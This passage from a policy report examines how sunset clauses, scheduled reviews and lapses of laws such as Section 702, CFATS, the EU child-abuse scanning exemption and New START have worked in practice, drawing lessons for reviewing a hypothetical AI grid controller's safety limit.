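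If Baugus and Bose are right, much of the reconsideration happens before the vote, and an agency that legislators renew unanimously may already have conceded a lot. But the agency concedes whatever the legislature wants, which isn't necessarily an improvement. If the grid controller's permission were about to expire, the consumer groups might get the operator to install better monitoring, or they might just as easily get it to lower their bills and leave the monitoring as it is.

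### Section 702

Individual laws with end dates get more attention than licensing boards, and few have had as much as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same database, which the FBI can search for Americans by name, also without a warrant. Congress passed the provision in 2008 and kept it in force for 18 years. For most of that time, members of both parties have tried to require warrants for searches about Americans.

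When Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024, an amendment requiring warrants failed in the House of Representatives on a tie, 212 to 212, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). With a vote that close on the main point in dispute, Congress can hardly have been renewing out of habit.

As the next deadline, 20 April 2026, approached, President Trump wanted 18 more months without changes. In the early hours of 17 April, the House blocked a five-year renewal with limited reforms, then rejected the 18-month version. House leaders had ruled out another vote on warrants that week. Congress settled for a ten-day stopgap extension, which kept the old terms in force while negotiations continued.

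On 29 April the House passed a renewal to 2029 by 235 votes to 191. The bill required government lawyers to approve FBI searches about Americans and made deliberate misuse a crime. But Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, and KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) called the bill "dead on arrival in the Senate". Within a day the Senate sent back a second stopgap, this one for 45 days, and the House accepted it.

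In June, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that on 11 June the House rejected another short extension and left for a recess. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that favours a warrant requirement, gives the result as 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants. House Democrats had said they would not support any extension unless the president withdrew his acting Director of National Intelligence, Bill Pulte, a former housing regulator. Section 702 lapsed for the first time a few days after the House vote.

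So Congress neither renewed the law nor decided to end it. The quarrel over Pulte had some relevance, since whether to grant a surveillance power depends partly on who will use it. Grayer (2026) reports in *FISA* that some Democrats who had previously supported the programme hesitated because they did not trust this administration. But better drafting of Section 702 could not have answered that objection.

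The lapse also had less effect than the deadline implied, because the surveillance court had approved the programme's yearly certifications in March, which let collection continue until 17 March 2027. In November 2026 the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate.

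### When laws do end

Some laws with end dates do end. Congress let the assault weapons ban expire in 2004, and part of Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act ended under its sunset clause in February 2007. Congress renewed several Patriot Act surveillance powers more than once, but they lapsed in March 2020 after the House of Representatives left without voting on an extension.

A lapse doesn't prove that legislators reconsidered a law, any more than a renewal does. When a law lapses because nobody voted, as in March 2020, its opponents may have won the argument, or the members may have run out of time. South Korea's law to help insolvent companies restructure their debts out of court ran from 2001 to 2005, from 2007 to 2010, and from May 2011 to 2013. If lapses counted as evidence of reconsideration, both gaps would count, though legislators brought the law back each time with minor changes and the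 same main content.

When a constraint such as the grid's blackout limit lapses by accident, the operator and the households that relied on it don't know whether it will be back in a month. If the limit had instead been dropped after a debate about its merits, the operator could plan on it staying gone.

### How renewal becomes routine

One cause of inertia is that renewing takes much less work than reviewing. Baugus and Bose estimate that a full review, including the legislature's action on it, takes from several hundred to several thousand hours of work. Changing a date takes almost none. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have postponed the prison department's abolition by replacing the year 2025 with 2027. An earlier Texas bill would have given the state's Higher Education Coordinating Board four more years in the same way. The prison department did get its full review and a 12-year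 renewal, so a postponement need not replace the real decision. But legislators can always postpone, and they are most tempted to when the decision is hard.

Stopgaps have a similar appeal. They prevent a lapse, and each is short enough to seem harmless. Section 702 had two in April 2026, and by June the House could not agree on a third. If the grid's parties could extend their limit by three months whenever talks stalled, they might spend years under terms that none of them had defended since 2027. They could cap the number of stopgaps, but then they would have to accept a lapse when the last one ran out.

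Legislators also bundle renewals into larger bills. By November 2026, supporters of Section 702 hoped to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year since 1961. Senator Mike Rounds said the Senate did not have two weeks to spend on surveillance alone. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw no other way to renew it that year. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of any must-pass bill. Members who want a warrant requirement can't vote for it separately in such a bill, so they have to accept the surveillance power as it stands or vote against the defence budget.

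Bundling a renewal with another measure can also defeat it, as happened with the digital currency ban in April. In both cases, the vote is weak evidence of what members think of the surveillance power. A grid regulator would create the same problem by renewing the blackout limit in the same document as next year's electricity tariffs.

Who does the review also matters. Australia puts end dates on most delegated legislation, the rules that ministers and agencies make under powers from parliament. Since 2015 these rules have expired after ten years unless renewed. In Britain, a 2013 Act let ministers put review or expiry clauses in the regulations they make. Under both systems, the part of government that wrote a rule usually reviews it, and officials who have administered a rule for ten years are unlikely to report that it was a mistake.

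Some American states have a milder version of this problem. According to Baugus and Bose, the governor's budget office does the first review in Illinois, and the Department of Regulatory Agencies does it in Colorado, so the executive branch reviews itself. Even independent reviewers get most of their information from people with an interest in the result. Baugus and Bose write that reviewers usually interview board members, staff and the licensed profession, and examine board minutes, financial audits, licensing data and complaint records, but only the complaints come from customers.

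The same would apply to an AI controller. The grid operator would hold nearly all the data on near misses and would probably employ most of the engineers who understood the controller. Texas partly addresses this problem by paying a separate staff to do only reviews and letting outsiders comment to them in confidence. The grid's parties could jointly hire such a staff and give it direct access to the controller's logs.

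Lobbying pushes towards renewal too, because those who gain from a rule notice its deadline and the general public mostly doesn't. Dentists, for example, have much more reason than patients to follow the fate of the dental board. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggested that agencies with more influence and more support from their constituents could easily resist change. If so, review most affects agencies with little influence or support, which are not necessarily the least useful ones.

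Kysar takes the lobbying objection further, arguing that every new deadline gives interest groups another occasion to lobby and legislators another occasion to profit from it. A legislator who profits this way has no reason to make a law permanent or to end it. On this view, frequent short renewals are a sign of trouble. Baugus and Bose doubt that this explains the state laws, since a legislature would hardly create a licensing board just to collect favours once every ten years. The objection seems stronger where deadlines come every year or two and a lot of money depends on them, which might well describe an agreement on frontier AI.

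### Evidence of a real decision

A high renewal rate does not prove inertia, because most of the rules may have been good. If nine out of ten licensing boards deserve to continue, a perfect reviewer would renew 90 per cent of them, only slightly fewer than a reviewer who renewed every board without reading the files. Most states have too few cases to distinguish careful review from inertia. Alaska renewed all 17 of its bodies in Baugus and Bose's table, but if each review had an 11 per cent chance of ending in termination, the average without Ohio, 17 renewals in a row would still have a 14 per cent chance of occurring (0.89¹⁷).

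Together, Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware and Arizona ended none of the 48 boards they reviewed. If these states were like the rest, the chance of that would be about 0.4 per cent, so they probably differed. Their reviewers may have been more lenient, or their boards may have been better to begin with, and the numbers don't show which. The parties to the grid agreement would have just one limit and one renewal every four years, so they could learn nothing from a renewal rate for decades.

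Looking at how people reached each decision helps distinguish real reconsideration from inertia. One good sign is that they gathered information about what had happened since the last renewal and that it affected the outcome. This is fairly easy to check in Texas, where the Sunset Advisory Commission publishes its staff's recommendations and then updates the report twice, first with its own decisions and then with what the legislature did. Anyone can see which proposals were dropped and at what stage, though not always why.

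It also matters whether some alternative had a real chance of winning. One did in 2024, when the vote on warrants was tied, even though Congress renewed the surveillance power. In April 2026, House leaders brought a renewal to the floor after keeping the main alternative from coming to a vote, so that alternative had no real chance. For the grid, the parties might have to vote separately on a tighter limit, a looser one and the present one before they could renew.

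The outcomes of reviews should also vary with the findings. In 2025 Texas continued one agency much as it was, took a function away from another and closed a third, and the reviewers explained the reasons for the difference in their reports. If every agency under review had been renewed for the same 12 years, the quality of the reports would hardly have mattered.

Reasons for a decision are easy to supply afterwards, so when the regulator, the operator and the consumer groups sign an agreement, they would do well to write down which results would make each of them want a different limit. They might agree that more than three near misses a year would call for a tighter limit, and that none, together with high costs, would call for a looser one. They could still renew the limit unchanged after five near misses a year, but they would have to explain why they had changed their minds.

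## Do scheduled reviews happen when nothing expires?

A rule under mandatory review stays in force even if the review never happens, so whoever has to organise the review loses little by putting it off. Governments have imposed review duties on themselves for decades, and in several cases auditors or watchdogs have checked whether officials carried them out.

### The European Union

Most new EU laws contain a review clause. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke (2024), in *Review clauses in EU legislation*, a study for the European Parliamentary Research Service, examined the 240 acts passed under the ordinary legislative procedure between January 2022 and September 2024. She found provisions for review, evaluation, monitoring or reporting in 178 of them, including the AI Act. 150 of these acts required a review or evaluation, and the other 28 had only lighter duties, such as a report on how member states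 were applying the law.

Emergency laws were the exception. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke examined 37 emergency measures from a period that included the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and 28 had no review clause. The EU had also adopted many such measures without first assessing their likely effects, so they were probably the laws that most needed review.

Her study covers what the clauses require, not whether the European Commission complies. *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, a European Court of Auditors (2018) audit, is the best evidence on compliance. It covered four Commission departments between 2013 and 2016. Of 85 reviews, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, or 16 months for full evaluations, and the Commission rarely explained the delays to the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments.

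Some of the delay arose because member states had often been late in applying the law or reporting on it, which left the Commission little to evaluate. Some deadlines are also too early. The Commission recommends collecting data for three to four years before an evaluation, but 40 of the 150 stronger clauses in Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke's count set a first review after two years.

A year's delay matters little for a law that will last for decades, as long as someone uses the review. The auditors found that 79 of 88 completed reviews set out clear conclusions or next steps. But none of the four departments routinely reported whether it had taken those steps. Within six months of publication, the Parliament reacted to 17 of 77 reports and the Council to 27, though either may have used them later.

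The Commission sometimes overlooked its own reviews too. In November 2013 it published a review of the rules for approving new vehicles, which warned that the laboratory test might not represent real driving, so cars on the road could emit more than the legal limit. The Commission's impact assessment for a proposal on vehicle emissions, published two months later, took no account of the warning. The "Dieselgate" scandal broke in September 2015, when Volkswagen was found to have fitted cars with software that recognised the test. The reviewers had not suspected cheating, but if the Commission had responded by requiring road tests, the excess emissions would probably have been discovered sooner.

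### Section 610 in the United States

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 was meant to protect small businesses from needlessly burdensome rules. Section 610 requires every federal agency to review any rule with a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities" within ten years of publishing it and to decide whether to keep, amend or rescind it. The Act does not define "significant" or "substantial".

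The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) reports that the Small Business Administration wrote to at least 83 departments and agencies in 1992 to ask how they were carrying out Section 610. Of the 55 that replied, only 13 had published the plan for reviews that the Act required. The administration had no power to compel the others, so it did not pursue them.

Little had changed by 2004. That June, agencies listed 416 forthcoming actions that could significantly affect small entities, but gave notice of only 35 reviews under Section 610. In December they gave notice of 31, of which 27 had already appeared in June. The Federal Communications Commission listed more than 100 such actions each time, but only two reviews. The comparison is rough because the forthcoming rules are not the ones due for their ten-year review, but the Congressional Research Service concluded that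 agencies were probably reviewing less than a tenth of the rules that affected small entities.

Agencies had several ways to argue that a rule was outside Section 610:

- They set a high threshold for a "significant" impact, so that few of their rules reached it.
- They attributed the impact to the statute that a rule carried out, or to the states that enforced it, instead of to the rule.
- They suggested that amending a rule might restart the ten-year clock, in which case an agency could avoid every review by making a small change once a decade.

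The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once decided that a rule did not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small businesses, even though it cost more than 5,000 of them over $5,000 each. In the two and a half years after Congress tried to strengthen the Act in 1996, the EPA certified 96 per cent of its proposed rules as having no significant impact on small entities, nearly 20 percentage points more than before.

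The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nine agencies completed more than 1,300 reviews of their rules between 2001 and 2006, more often by choice than because a law required it. The voluntary reviews were also more likely to lead to changes. An agency that chooses which rules to review will pick the ones it already suspects of working badly, so this difference doesn't show that requiring reviews makes them worse. It does suggest that under a fixed timetable, agencies spend much of their effort reviewing rules that nobody is worried about.

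American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, written more than 40 years after the section took effect, again blames vague definitions and the lack of consequences for agencies that skip reviews.

### Post-implementation reviews in Britain

Since 2015, British ministers have had to put a review clause in any regulation they make that affects business, or state why one isn't appropriate (RPC, 2025). The RPC, or Regulatory Policy Committee, is an independent watchdog that checks the government's forecasts of a new rule's effects and its later reviews of the actual effects. A department normally has five years to complete a review.

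The committee reported in 2021 that departments were completing only 40 per cent of reviews on time. RPC's *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024) reports that the RPC had given opinions on over 140 forecasts since December 2020. It would have expected a similar number of reviews but had seen 30. About a third of those reviews recommended revising the rule, which did not always mean loosening it. The environment department, for example, recommended extending compulsory microchipping from dogs to cats.

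In April 2025 the committee tried to embarrass departments into completing their reviews by publishing a league table of the 85 that were overdue (RPC, 2025). Its chair also wrote to the heads of the eight departments with four or more overdue reviews. All eight replied with some kind of commitment, though the Treasury committed only to publishing its reviews "in due course". By December the number of overdue reviews had fallen to 47.

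RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that the number of overdue reviews was still 47 the following May, because new reviews had become overdue about as fast as departments finished old ones. The Ministry of Justice and the Health and Safety Executive had cleared their backlogs. The environment department, which had 56 overdue reviews in 2023, had one left, which was awaiting publication. But the energy department had missed its promised completion dates of 2025 and then April 2026, and the committee could only write again.

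The government's list, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), contains 47 overdue reviews. Judging by their titles, 22 concern rules made in 2015 or 2016. These rules are waiting either for a first review that is about five years late or for a second one. They cover subjects including fracking in protected areas, planning for hazardous substances and information that care providers must not falsify.

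The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, describes a comparison that found reviews more regular and robust in Australia, the United States and the EU than in Britain. The US result is surprising given the Section 610 record, unless the comparison gives weight to American agencies' voluntary reviews. The EU's lead does not come from punctuality, since the auditors found only 16 of 85 reviews on time.

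Finishing the backlog of reviews would not guarantee change either. RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) says that reviews too often find a regulation working less well than it should "and yet nothing changes".

### Air-quality standards

The American air-quality standards have a better record of being revised, but not of being reviewed on time. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits for six common pollutants: ozone, particles, lead, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide. Since 1980 the agency has had to review each limit every five years and revise it where appropriate. The old limit applies until the EPA replaces it.

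A review has five main steps:

1. The EPA asks for new research and publishes a plan of the questions it will consider.
2. Its scientists assess the evidence on how the pollutant affects health and the environment.
3. Its staff estimate the risks that would remain under the present limit and under alternatives, and describe which limits the evidence could support.
4. An independent committee of seven, including a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, examines the drafts and advises whether to change the limit.
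5. The head of the EPA proposes to keep or change it, takes public comments and makes a final decision. If the proposal differs in an important way from the committee's advice, the EPA has to explain why.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. But the Clean Air Act lets any person sue the agency for failing to perform a duty over which it has no discretion, and a missed five-year deadline is hard to dispute. Health and environmental groups have repeatedly sued on this basis. A judge then sets a timetable or approves one that the two sides have negotiated.

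| Pollutant | Previous decision | Court timetable | New decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 1987 | 1994 | 1997 | First separate limits for fine particles |
| Lead | 1978 | 2005 | 2008 | Limit cut from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Carbon monoxide | 1994 | 2008 | 2011 | Limits from 1971 kept |
| Fine particles | 2006 | 2012 | 2012 | Annual limit cut from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre |
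| Ozone | 2008 | 2014 | 2015 | Limit cut from 75 to 70 parts per billion |

The lead case shows the harm a missed review can do. By the 1990s researchers had linked lead to lower intelligence in children at levels doctors had once thought harmless, but the EPA had not changed the limit it set in 1978. The Missouri Coalition for the Environment and residents of Herculaneum, a Missouri town with a large lead smelter, eventually sued the EPA. A federal judge ordered a review in 2005, and in 2008 the EPA made the limit ten times stricter.

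These suits determine when the EPA must act but not what it must conclude, so they cannot fully explain the stricter limits. The carbon monoxide review also followed a court timetable, and it left the limits unchanged. The suits also depend on someone having the money and patience to bring them. A court ordered the EPA to review its limit for lead 27 years after the limit was first set.

### Voters and state constitutions

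Fourteen American states have a review that officials can't easily postpone. Their constitutions require a referendum every 10 to 20 years on whether to call a convention to revise the constitution, which is close to what Jefferson asked for in 1816. Michigan holds one every 16 years. The question goes on the ballot automatically, so politicians don't have to find time for it or agree that it is needed.

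Voters nearly always say no. They last called a convention through one of these automatic questions in Rhode Island in 1984. A majority isn't always enough. In Maryland in 2010, 54 per cent of those who answered the question voted for a convention, but the state requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election, including those who leave the question blank.

Michigan voted again on whether to call a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that 75.6 per cent had voted no with 16 per cent of votes counted. Voters had also rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History*, the question will next be on the ballot in 2042.

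This could be renewal by inertia, or people may be content with their constitution. The form of the question probably matters too, because a yes would have sent 148 elected delegates to reconsider the whole document. Voters could have rejected the result, but they had no way of knowing beforehand what the delegates would propose. On the same day, Michigan's voters approved new limits on political donations by a wide margin, so they were willing to change a particular rule when they could read the change first.

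If the grid's parties had to vote every four years on whether to reopen the entire agreement, they might likewise refuse each time because they fear losing terms they like. They would be more likely to consider a specific proposal, such as changing the blackout limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150.

### Conditions for an effective review

Access to a court alone is not enough to make officials hold a review. Small businesses can also sue over Section 610, but they must first show that it covers the rule in question, and the Act largely lets the agency decide that. The Clean Air Act specifies the limits and the interval, so a judge can easily see whether the EPA is late. The grid agreement should therefore specify which limit must be reviewed and by what date, with no exception for limits the regulator considers unimportant.

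It also needs someone outside the regulator who can enforce the date. A court could do this for an agreement between a national regulator and companies, but governments that have agreed on a specification for advanced AI may not accept one. They could instead let any party start the review once the date has passed, at the expense of whoever was supposed to organise it. The British experience suggests that publicity would help for a while, since overdue reviews fell by almost half in eight months, but departments that didn't mind the embarrassment could carry on as before.

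Reviewers need time and money to do the work. British departments review their own rules alongside their other work, and Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, argue that governments often give regulatory policy too little priority. Texas instead pays a separate staff to do its sunset reviews. Requiring fewer reviews also leaves more time and money for each one. The Congressional Research Service noted that American agencies issue thousands of final rules a year, including ones that set the opening hours of bridges, and suggested that Congress could require reviews only of the roughly 70 "major" rules, or of the about 300 "significant" ones.

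Reviewers' independence is harder to secure than their budget. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of outside specialists advising its committee on particles, and in 2020 it kept the fine-particle limit at 12. In 2024, under a different president, the agency cut the limit to 9, and opponents challenged that decision in court. Scientists can reasonably disagree about such a limit, but a party that can dismiss reviewers mid-review has much control over their findings. If the grid's parties hire joint review staff, they should appoint them for a fixed period, so that the operator alone cannot remove them.

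Reviewers also need a clear test to apply and the data to apply it. The Clean Air Act requires limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not weigh the cost of compliance when it sets them. In two-thirds of the 80 completed EU reviews that the auditors examined, the reviewers acknowledged limitations in their data. Of 102 laws, 29 had no clause requiring member states to monitor the effects, and some reviewers discovered only at the end that nobody had collected what they needed. If the grid operator doesn't start recording near misses in 2027, the reviewers in 2030 can't recover them.

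Finally, someone has to respond to the findings. The EPA must give reasons when its proposal departs from the committee's advice, and opponents can use weak reasons against it in court. The Parliament and the Council have no similar duty to answer the Commission's reviews, and they mostly didn't respond within six months. The grid agreement could require each party to accept or reject every recommendation in writing within 90 days. The operator could still reject a tighter limit and keep the old one, but it would have to do so publicly and address the evidence.

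## Have expired rules left dangerous gaps?

A missed sunset deadline, unlike a missed review, leaves the parties without the rule. The danger depends on which rule ended and how people behave while it is gone.

Five lapses between 2001 and 2026 show the main possibilities when a rule expires. One ended a requirement that American chemical plants protect themselves from terrorists. Two ended permissions for companies, one to share information about hackers and the other to scan private messages for images of child abuse. The remaining two ended a mutual limit on American and Russian nuclear weapons and a US government power to control exports.

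### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required American sites that held dangerous chemicals to report them to the government and follow a security plan, which inspectors checked. Congress authorised the programme in 2006 and had to renew it every few years. It lapsed on 28 July 2023.

The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House of Representatives passed a two-year extension of CFATS by 409 votes to 1. Two days before the deadline, the Senate failed to take up the bill after Senator Rand Paul objected. The Press Herald reported his argument that such rules favour big businesses by making it harder for new companies to enter the market.

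The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, lost its authority over about 3,300 high-risk sites, according to the notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). It could only encourage them to keep up their security and offer them ChemLock, a voluntary scheme. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) reports that, by the agency's own account, the lapse stopped about 160 inspections a month and terrorism checks on 9,000 people a month who had access to dangerous chemicals.

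After four months the agency put the number of unchecked employees at 36,000, which is just four times the monthly figure. It also estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired chemicals that needed better protection, but it can hardly have counted them, because sites no longer had to report what they held.

These figures measure lost activity, which is hard to convert into danger. Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* quotes an agency official who said the checks had identified more than 10 people with possible ties to terrorism over the life of the programme. At that rate, a four-month gap might let through one such person or none.

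Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* reports that more than a third of inspections had found a security gap, so during the lapse the agency was missing more than 50 faulty sites a month. Nobody appears to have linked an attack to the lapse, but the programme had still not resumed two years after it ended.

### Sharing information about hackers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just as Congress failed to pass a funding bill and much of the government shut down.

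Congress revived the Act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for several days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A second extension ran to the end of September, and a third runs to 11 December 2026.

Rand Paul was again the main obstacle, this time as chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the Act. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he would support a long renewal only with an amendment that stopped the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Act deals with technical data about threats, not with what people post. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee, accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials and had tried to influence how platforms moderated posts. The equivalent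 House committee had voted unanimously to renew the Act until 2035.

The gaps seem to have done little damage. On the first day, the Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins*, 2025). Companies kept sharing, although Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) notes that they had to reassess the legal risks. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had no reason to play down the harm.

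He had also noticed that the government was issuing fewer threat alerts, but he blamed staff and budget cuts. Someone who only compared the number of alerts before and after September 2025 might have blamed the lapse.

Companies may also have expected Congress to restore their protection retroactively, which it did. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that the extension signed on 3 February 2026 applied from the original expiry date. Backdating works well for legal protection because the lawsuits it guards against come later. A backdated blackout limit might let the regulator fine the grid operator, but it would not undo a blackout.

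Another drawback of the short renewals is that they leave the 2015 definitions in place. Daniel thinks these cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like to add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. Industry groups fear that another lapse would do more harm than the earlier ones. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes their warning that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and patching software vulnerabilities, depends on the Act. Congress has since extended the Act, so their prediction has not been tested.

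### Scanning private messages

European Union privacy law generally forbids companies from monitoring private messages without their users' consent. From 2021, a temporary exemption let them scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material while the EU negotiated a permanent law. The EU later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

Nearly everyone involved wanted to extend the exemption again, but they disagreed about its scope. On 11 March the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a narrower version lasting until August 2027, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. The member governments insisted on two more years with no changes. The talks collapsed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later the Parliament rejected the two-year version by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption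 lapsed.

Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned of a "drastic" fall in tips about abuse. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* shows that the EU's police agency had similar fears. A similar gap had opened in December 2020, when a new legal definition brought messaging services under the privacy rules before any exemption existed, according to Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) reports that the American centre, which collects companies' reports of abuse and passes them to the police, then saw reports about the EU fall by about 58 per cent. That gap arose because a rule widened rather than expired, but it left companies with the same doubt about whether they could scan.

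Nothing like that happened in 2026, at least in Germany. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day from NCMEC in June. The number had dipped slightly, but the BKA said that the number often fluctuates and that it had found no concrete link to the lapse. Meister writes for netzpolitik.org, which campaigns for digital rights, and he argues that the exemption is unnecessary. But he published the BKA's answer in full, and that answer contradicted the BKA's own forecast.

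The tips probably held up because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports. Meister says they relied on other EU law and their own terms of service. It is unclear whether the scanning was lawful. NCMEC stated on its website that platforms could no longer scan. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images and campaigned for renewal, says in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that scanning without the exemption was not explicitly prohibited.

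A steady flow of tips does not rule out harm to children. Some smaller services may have stopped scanning, and in July the BKA's president still spoke of a gap in detection (*Keine Entwarnung*, BKA, 2026). However, only about half of the tips concern anything criminal, so a fall in the total would overstate the loss of tips about crimes.

The EU restored the exemption on 31 July, after a lapse of 119 days. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the exemption now runs until April 2028 and excludes messages protected by end-to-end encryption. The governments got the later date they wanted. They accepted the Parliament's changes, which narrowed the exemption, because they wanted it back without delay, so the lapse apparently led to a compromise that the deadline had not.

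### Nuclear weapons

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

The Russian and American presidents had both spoken well of keeping New START's limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe them for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty ended, he wrote that he wanted experts to work on a better one. The wish for a better treaty had helped to end the existing one before anyone had drafted a replacement, and Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) notes that no negotiations on new limits were under way.

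Verification under New START had already collapsed before the treaty expired, so the expiry removed less than headlines implied. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Some people were already calling New START a "zombie" treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

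New START's legal limit ended in February, along with promises such as not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring. Supporters of arms control predict a faster arms race, but it would take years to know whether they are right. New START also differs from the other cases because each country's restraint depended partly on its confidence in the other's. If American planners suspect that Russia is adding warheads, they have a reason to add some too, even if Russia has added none.

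The treaty's inspections and exchanges of data would have been the best way to settle such a suspicion. If two governments agreed on a limit for their most advanced AI systems, they could reduce this problem by having the inspections expire later than the limit. For a year or two after the limit lapsed, each would still know what the other was doing.

### Export controls

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the US government require licences for exports with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computers. It expired on 20 August 2001. That September the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a replacement, but House committees could not agree on how far to loosen the controls for business, and the bill died.

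Exporters still needed licences after the Export Administration Act expired in August 2001. Three days before it expired, President George W. Bush had signed Executive Order 13222, which declared a national emergency and kept the controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Such an emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, so Bush and his successors continued it every August. Congress passed a new law, with no end date, in August 2018. Presidents had bridged earlier lapses in the same way, including one from 1994 to 2000.

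The emergency powers were a weaker substitute for the Act. For the first few years, the maximum civil fine for violating national security controls was about a tenth of what it had been. The Commerce Department's enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to work as special deputy marshals. But the controls stayed in force throughout, which may be one reason Congress took 17 years to replace the Act.

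### Lapses despite support

No majority voted to end the measure for good in any of the four cases that went before a legislature. A majority can want a measure to continue without agreeing on the terms, as the European Parliament's two votes in March 2026 show. In the US Senate, one member can stop a bill that nearly everyone else would pass, especially when a deadline or a recess is close.

A measure's popularity may even give more leverage to anyone who can block its renewal. Paul could demand a change to the law on free speech because so many other senators wanted to renew the information-sharing act. Section 702, the surveillance power, lapsed in June 2026 partly because of a quarrel over an appointment. Similarly, if the consumer groups badly want to keep the grid's blackout limit, the operator can refuse to renew it until they accept higher electricity prices.

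### Predicted and measured harm

| Measure | What ended | Length of gap | Harm predicted | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical security | A duty | Over two years | Terrorists exploit weaker security | Fewer inspections and checks, no known attack |
| Sharing of cyber threats | A permission | About six weeks, then several days | Companies share less | Little change, according to Daniel |
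| Scanning of messages | A permission | 119 days | Drastic fall in tips to police | Slight fall in Germany, no link found |
| New START | A mutual limit | Since February 2026 | Faster arms race | Too early to measure |
| Export controls | A power | 17 years under emergency powers | Loss of control over sensitive exports | Lower fines, weaker police powers |

Most of the warnings came from people who wanted the measure renewed. CISA ran the chemical programme, the BKA uses the tips, and the companies that lobbied for the information-sharing act are legally protected by it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a letter in which 35 business associations urged Congress to extend that Act until 2035. Such groups know the subject well, but they gain from making a lapse sound alarming, and the BKA's forecast was wrong.

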